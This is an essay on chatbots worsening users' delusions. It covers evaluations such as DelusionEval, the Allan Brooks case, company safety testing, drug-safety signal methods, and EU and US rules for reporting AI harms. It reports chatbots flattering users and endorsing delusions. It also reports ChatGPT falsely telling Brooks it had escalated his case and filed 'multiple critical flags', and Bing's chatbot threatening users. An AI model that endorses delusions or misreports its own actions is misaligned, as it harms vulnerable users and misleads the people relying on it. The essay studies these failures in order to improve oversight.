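OpenAI could have run a version of this test in 2023. Sixteen conversations of 12 messages come to 192 messages, which one person could type into ChatGPT in a few days. Au Yeung and colleagues scored the last nine replies in each conversation for delusions, or 144 per chatbot. A clinician who spent five minutes on each would need 12 hours. Other tests that now exist would have been harder to run:

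| Test | What it requires | Feasible in August 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted conversations scored by clinicians | A psychiatrist and a few days | Yes |
| Conversations with an AI model playing the user | A model that can stay in character for 20 turns | Probably, but crudely |
| Searches of the company's own chats | Software to label messages, and privacy rules | Probably |
| Replays of chats that harmed real users | Known victims willing to share their chats | No |

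Before the test, OpenAI could have decided to retrain ChatGPT if clinicians found that it had endorsed a delusion in at least eight of the 144 replies. A chatbot that endorsed delusions 2% of the time would reach eight only about 1% of the time, and one that did so 10% of the time would reach it about 98% of the time. (These odds treat the replies as independent. A chatbot that has agreed once in a conversation is more likely to agree again, so a real test would be less precise.)

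ChatGPT would probably have failed. The best evidence comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replayed 589 extracts from the real chats of 18 people who said chatbot use had harmed them. Most extracts were about 20 messages long. The chatbot being tested received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which an AI judge scored. GPT-4 Turbo, first released in November 2023, scored 32% for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion. GPT-4o scored about 50%, and GPT-5.4, a much newer model, scored 16%. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers chose extracts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and the model being tested had to continue from there.

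OpenAI had no test for this problem. The rise from 32% to 50% suggests that if it had scored every new model from 2023 onwards, it would probably have seen the problem get worse when GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a year before newspapers began reporting the cases.

### Why the trigger has to come first

Robert Kehoe and DuPont promised to act on proof of harm, but neither said what evidence would be enough, so both could keep asking for more.

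OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2025. It had worked with MIT researchers to study heavy users of ChatGPT, and published troubling findings that March. According to a *New York Times* article republished by the MIT Media Lab, the findings led OpenAI's safety researchers to think of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. The company dropped the idea and returned to it months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

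The critics may have been right that the study was too small, but people should raise that objection before a study starts, when researchers can still make it bigger and nobody knows which side the result will favour. A reminder to take a break is also one of the least burdensome precautions possible, so even weak evidence was probably enough to justify trying it.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

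Allan Brooks, a Toronto father, spent nearly a month under the delusion that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. With his permission, Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, later analysed all of Brooks's ChatGPT conversations from that time, more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

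The tools were classifiers, programs that label messages automatically. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and made them public earlier in 2025. Futurism reports that they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement", and that more than 90% affirmed how unique he was. The first figure comes from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

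These percentages would mean more with a comparison. ChatGPT was flattering many people that spring, and the classifiers might have flagged plenty of harmless conversations about poems or business plans. Adler had only one user's transcripts, so he couldn't check, but OpenAI could have run the same classifiers on a random sample of chats to find out how unusual Brooks's were.

OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

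Brooks also tried to warn OpenAI. When he told ChatGPT that the company needed to know what had happened, it replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". Both claims were false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send such reports. Brooks then wrote to the support team, describing severe psychological effects and offering his transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm, and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes.

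Brooks wasn't a specialist, so his complaint isn't the kind of early warning this report covers. But a psychiatrist writing to the same address in 2025 would probably have got a similar answer. By March of that year, OpenAI's executives were also receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT. The company had the classifiers, the complaints and the study of heavy users, but apparently nobody was responsible for putting them together.

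### What companies do now

OpenAI now does much more testing. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with its mental health work by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. The company maps out a type of harm, measures it, has outside experts review its definitions, changes the model and measures again.

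OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. By its automated scoring, the model behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August 2025. The same written guides defined good behaviour in both the training and the scoring, so the model may have improved mainly at what the guides cover. Clinicians who compared replies found a smaller but still large improvement, with the updated GPT-5 giving 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so no scoring system could match all of them.

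OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company has begun simulating long mental health conversations, which is close to what Østergaard's warning called for. Anthropic was working on having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about grandiose ideas, according to Longreads (2025).

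Outsiders are testing chatbots too, sometimes with the companies' money. OpenAI and Google supported the work on *DelusionEval*. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could help show whether the chats or the symptoms came first.

The companies have made less progress on receiving warnings. In March 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that rewards people for reporting safety problems, but it mostly covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of company information and ways of evading account restrictions. Other harms to users may qualify case by case if the reporter can show a direct path to harm and a specific fix. Østergaard had neither in 2023, so under these rules OpenAI could have correctly rejected his editorial as out of scope.

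### Would companies drown in warnings?

A company with hundreds of millions of users gets a huge number of complaints. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny team that is assigned to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Automatic flags don't solve this. If one conversation in 10,000 is feeding a delusion, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations will be feeding a delusion. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem.

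But a company can test a specialist's warning without finding each person at risk. It only needs to know whether a new model gets flagged more often than the old one, and errors that are the same for both models largely cancel out. There are also far fewer specialists with a specific prediction than users with a complaint. Testing 100 warnings like the one in the worked example would cost £10 million, and the resulting precautions another £23 million. Those precautions would prevent about £80 million of harm, even though 98 of the warnings were wrong. A company could also use one set of conversations to test several similar warnings.

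### Who chooses the experts and the tests

A company that picks its own advisers can pick people who will agree with it. Even if they disagree, the company can overrule them, as OpenAI could when its council reportedly opposed erotic chat unanimously. Clinicians who rate replies have even less influence if the company decides which conversations they see. Letting the expert who gave the warning suggest some of the test conversations and comment on the trigger before the test is run would help. If the expert agrees beforehand that a certain result would count against the warning, that result is harder to dismiss later as a whitewash.

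Poor tests are a more serious problem, because a company may take a clean result as proof of safety. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using another AI model as the user. They tested each model through the ChatGPT website and through the API, which programmers and most researchers use. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. When they tested the same API again two months later, the results had reversed. Companies can at least test the product that people use, and they know when they have changed it.

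The length of a test conversation also matters. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversations, failures to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30% to 41%. GPT-4o also scored only 50% for delusional behaviour when they replayed the extracts, compared with 86% for the original replies. Part of that gap arose because they had picked bad conversations, but the original chats may also have included memories and hidden instructions that the replay lacked. Morrin et al. (2026) similarly argue that risk builds up over a long dialogue, which short tests miss. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) urges caution about the whole method because imaginary users may not write as real ones do.

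A clean result should therefore reassure a company less when the test is more likely to miss real harms. In the worked example, a clean result lowers the chance of harm from 2% to about 0.5%. If the test caught only 30% of real harms, the chance would fall only to about 1.6%. OpenAI also has AI models review millions of conversations for faults that nobody specified in advance, which could catch some of what a planned test misses.

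### Secrecy and money

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep chat logs and full descriptions of safety tests private. The logs can contain people's most personal thoughts, and the descriptions can help a competitor or make the tests easier to cheat. But a company can still reply to a warning with the prediction, the number of conversations, the trigger and the result.

Companies also choose what to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, says they tend to share information that suggests they have the problem under control. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress come from its own classifiers, and Diel and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has verified them. If a company announced each test and its trigger before running it, outsiders would at least notice when it didn't publish a result.

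Money is the harder problem, because the worked example counts everybody's losses and the company may bear only £5 million of the £100 million. Testing, and acting on a bad result, would then save the company an expected £40,000, which is less than the £100,000 cost of the test. The plan would pay for itself only if the company bore at least £41 million of the loss. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore refuse to test, though managers may do so anyway, out of conscience or to protect the company's reputation.

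## What regulators could do: from drug-safety reporting to AI law

A company that counts only its own losses may refuse to test a warning even when the test would benefit society more than it costs. A regulator can require the test, but it then has to sort through many reports, most of them weakly supported and many of them wrong. Drug regulators have handled such reports since the thalidomide disaster.

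### How drug regulators handle weak evidence

Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to a national authority, and drug companies must pass on the serious ones they hear about. In the United States, a company has 15 calendar days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected, even if nobody has shown that the drug caused it. According to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, the 15 days start when anyone who works for the company first receives the information.

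Regulators then search the reports for safety signals. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the European procedure, which has five main steps:

| Step | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff and software search reports, studies and journals | Database search at least every six months |
| Validation | Staff check that the link is new and the evidence good enough to pursue | No standard limit |
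| Confirmation | A designated national regulator or committee member decides whether the EU's drug-safety committee should examine it | 30 days |
| Assessment | Companies send more data and the committee reviews it | Usually two months for each |
| Recommendation | The committee says what should happen next | After each discussion |

During validation, staff look for much the same features that made the 1963 drug reports convincing, such as patients falling ill again after restarting the drug. A plausible mechanism also helps, but it would rarely be enough alone. Østergaard's 2023 editorial, which was not based on any cases, would probably have failed at this step. Drug regulators can be that strict because companies have already tested a drug on animals and people before selling it.

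The committee can recommend anything from no action to a procedure that may end with the drug's withdrawal. In between, it can ask for a new study, a change to the label or a letter to doctors. Some of these steps are much more disruptive than others, so they require stronger evidence. A 10% chance that the drug causes a serious side effect might justify a line on the label but not the loss of a useful drug.

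### The proportional reporting ratio

A large database holds too many reports for anyone to read them all, so software looks for products with an unusually high share of reports about one problem. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the usual measures. The simplest is the proportional reporting ratio:

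[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that mention both the product and the problem, and b is the number that mention the product but not the problem. The other two letters are the same counts for all other products.

Suppose a regulator collected reports about software, and delusions came up in 12 of the 400 reports on one chatbot and in 60 of the 20,000 reports on all other products. Those shares are 3% and 0.3%, a ratio of 10. If delusions were only as common in the chatbot's reports as in the others, about one of its 400 reports would mention them.

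A common rule is to look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistic called chi-square is at least 4. Chi-square grows as chance becomes a worse explanation for the difference. Here it is about 74, and the chatbot easily meets all three conditions.

The ratio doesn't measure risk, because it leaves out how many people use the product. If another 1,600 people complained about the chatbot's billing, delusions would make up only 0.6% of its reports and the ratio would fall to 2, even though the risk hadn't changed. Conversely, if newspaper articles about delusions prompted 12 more relatives to write in, the ratio would rise to about 19. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore want clinicians to read the reports behind a high ratio before anyone draws conclusions from it, and they criticize the many published studies that treat the ratio as proof of danger.

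The choice of comparison matters even more for chatbots. If every chatbot fed delusions equally and a regulator compared them only with each other, each would have a ratio of about 1. The regulator would have to include search engines, games and other software to see the problem.

### Deaths reported, drugs still on sale

Even good detection doesn't guarantee quick action. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, identified 95 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn, somewhere in the world, with deaths as a stated reason. For the 81 launched after 1950, the delays were:

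| Time from first reported death to first withdrawal | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Within a year | 31 (38%) |
| In the second year | 12 (15%) |
| More than two years | 38 (47%) |

People reported deaths sooner for newer drugs, but the time from that report to the drug's withdrawal did not consistently shrink over sixty years. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, and no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden let it back on the market in 1995 and withdrew it again four years later.

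Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked at harms of every kind in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn everywhere they were sold.

These figures probably make regulators look slower than they were. One death seldom shows that a drug was responsible, and a regulator may have added warnings long before the withdrawal, but the 2015 study had no data on such warnings. Both studies also cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so they leave out drugs that came under suspicion and turned out to be safe, where waiting was the right decision. The European guideline first took effect in July 2012, after the last withdrawal in the 2015 study, so that study can't show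 whether the guideline's deadlines help.

But waiting often didn't bring much better evidence. In 79 of the 95 cases (83%), the decision to withdraw the drug still rested on case reports, the same kind of evidence that had first raised suspicion, though there were presumably more of them by then.

Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators consider suspending a drug temporarily while they investigate reported deaths. Natalizumab, for example, went off the market after deaths and later returned with safeguards. Suspension makes sense when patients have an alternative, but it could kill people who depend on the drug. Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, partly blames earlier failures, including hidden information about harm in trials and weak monitoring after approval.

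### What carries over to chatbots

Psychiatrists have started asking for similar safeguards for AI. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to test chatbots before release, monitor them afterwards and report adverse events.

Much of the public record currently comes from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, covers the Danish search of 54,000 patients' records. It says that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health, although the researchers acknowledged that their study didn't show causation. A clinician's report with dates, symptoms, medication and chat excerpts would be far more useful.

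A rule like the American one for drugs would also have changed how OpenAI handled Allan Brooks's complaint. His first email to support would probably have started the 15-day reporting period.

The law would have to define a reportable event narrowly. OpenAI's estimate implied that some 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each case were reportable, one company could send a regulator more reports in a week than the regulator's staff could read in years. A more practical rule would require a report when a user, relative or clinician tells the company about serious harm.

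Chatbots also change every few weeks, whereas drugs stay the same for years. If 12 reports about a chatbot were spread evenly over six versions, each version would have two, which is below the usual minimum of three. Reports therefore need to record the version and the date, and analysts need to examine related versions both separately and together. The European timetable of 30 days plus two periods of two months takes about five months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so an assessment that slow would often be about a model the company had already replaced.

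In another way, though, AI is easier to regulate than drugs. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and users could keep chatting. Temporarily suspending one update usually does much less harm than suspending a drug, so weaker evidence can justify it.

### Europe's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act has a formal channel for expert warnings. A scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more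 than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, not proof. An alert must give the facts and reasons behind it and name a contact at the company, according to Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu. A well-argued speculative warning could therefore qualify if it named a specific harm. It is less clear when a harm to scattered individuals becomes a risk "at Union level".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

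1. Any member may start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. If at least three members request it, the chair may arrange a public hearing to gather evidence.
3. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request changes to it. Otherwise it closes the alert.

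This is much faster than the procedure for drugs, but the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can delay its decision by asking for more information. It must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request to obtain a company's documents, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. Members also receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they appear to be unpaid when they prepare an alert on their own initiative. That would weaken their incentive to do the part of the job that depends most on independence.

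An outside specialist such as Østergaard can't send an alert, so they would have to persuade a panel member to take up the warning and a majority to support it. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the members' experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. The panel is well placed to judge a warning about cyberattacks, but would probably need outside help to judge one about psychosis.

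The channel also opened late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from that August, during the year before it gained full enforcement powers. The Commission didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months. The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August, and the office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel first met in person on 23 November.

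No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, but the Commission can act without one. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Act also requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to a person's health.

### American laws, bills and promises

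The United States has one important state law, a federal investigation, several proposals and a voluntary agreement, but no equivalent of the European panel.

| Channel | How it works | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the public can report them too | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents and testimony about unfair or deceptive practices | Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and possibly others |
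| Three proposals in Congress | Would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models | None is law |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal safety teams and outside auditors | Auditors due by 31 December |

SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same period as for drugs, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But it was written for catastrophes, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that worsened delusions in thousands of people, one at a time.

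The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act on such harms. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. A year later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Such demands are a good way to get information that companies haven't volunteered. But the agency chooses whom to investigate and has no duty to answer a specialist who writes to it.

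Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the proposals in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give a federal reviewer something like Frances Kelsey's power. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A user who became deluded might not count as a third party. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

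The accord is the quickest of these measures to take effect, and the weakest. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will therefore start before those standards are settled. Each company also hires its own auditor, which raises the same problem as industry-funded research. An auditor could still help by checking whether the company had tested the early warnings it received.

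### How much evidence should come first?

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, saying that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a technology investor, wants governments to wait to introduce new kinds of rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to publish, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and a good record can hide a serious fault, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded. Companies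 may also have a reason not to look for problems, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a danger can be used against them in court.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by restricting the release of certain models. Process regulation sets rules for how developers work, such as requiring them to register models or report incidents. The researchers accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list 15 process measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU had enacted requirements for both incident reports and monitoring after release.

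Casper and colleagues are harsh on a group of 17 researchers who had called for science-based AI policy, and point out that five of them had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the group's proposal carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The group wanted strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, which is close to what Casper and colleagues say about substantive rules.

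Critics of precaution argue that it harms people too. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly through trial and error. In his view, if nobody may try anything until it is proven safe, people lose discoveries that would have protected them from older dangers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both carry risks. For example, keeping a drug off the market spares some people its side effects but leaves others untreated.

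Good evidence supports this objection. The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the withdrawal of Debendox both hurt people without preventing any known harm. Restricting chatbots could cause similar losses. In the Danish records, nearly as many patients had used chatbots constructively as seemed to have been harmed by them, and a rule keeping psychiatric patients away from chatbots would affect both groups.

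But trial and error works only if somebody notices the errors and can correct them. The trial of leaded petrol lasted half a century, and for most of that time nobody could measure the harm. CFCs couldn't be removed once they had reached the upper atmosphere. Wildavsky's argument is therefore a good reason for incident reporting, and Sunstein himself favours some precaution against catastrophes.

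The case for process regulation has weaknesses as well. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is fair for registering a model, but outside assessments and continuous monitoring cost more, and small developers would find them hardest to afford. Reports also do little good if nobody follows them up, as with the 56 drug signals that no later study confirmed. They can also mislead people. Casper and colleagues say new information would lead to stricter rules only if it persuaded policymakers. But lawsuits, rather than a regulator, drove Debendox off the market, and a raw count of incidents could do the same to a harmless product.

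Policymakers also hear more from the technology industry than from others. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the industry. They knew the technology, but few could have said much about the harms that doctors see.

### Measures both sides could accept

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. The newer law mostly requires companies to publish and report things, which suggests that someone who demands evidence can accept a law that produces it. Several other measures should appeal to both sides for the same reason:

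- **Reports of serious psychological harm.** Companies would have 15 days to pass on what users, relatives or clinicians told them, with the model's version and the date. Regulators would publish the numbers only with an explanation of what they can't show.
- **A reply to specialists.** Any qualified specialist could send a regulator a warning that named a harm and a way to test it. The regulator would have to answer within a fixed time and give reasons, which the EU's rules on alerts don't require.
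- **Required tests.** If a test was cheap and the possible harm serious, the regulator could order the company to run it and publish the result, even if the warning would probably turn out to be wrong.
- **Expiry dates.** A restriction based on a speculative warning would end after a year, say, unless the regulator renewed it with new evidence. A false alarm would then be less likely to outlast the evidence against it.

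Governments could also try these rules on a few companies first. Under a 2012 regulation, every drug company in the EU was supposed to monitor the central database of side effects continuously. Regulators instead began in 2018 with a limited list of drugs, and the EU revised the requirement in 2025 based on what they learned, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management*.

The two sides are unlikely to agree on approval before release. Kelsey could hold back thalidomide with little harm to patients because other sleeping pills existed. Delaying a new chatbot is often similarly harmless when the previous version still works, but delaying a model that could speed up medical research is less likely to be harmless. A rule that required approval for every advanced model would treat both kinds alike, so its supporters need to show that regulators could tell them apart quickly.
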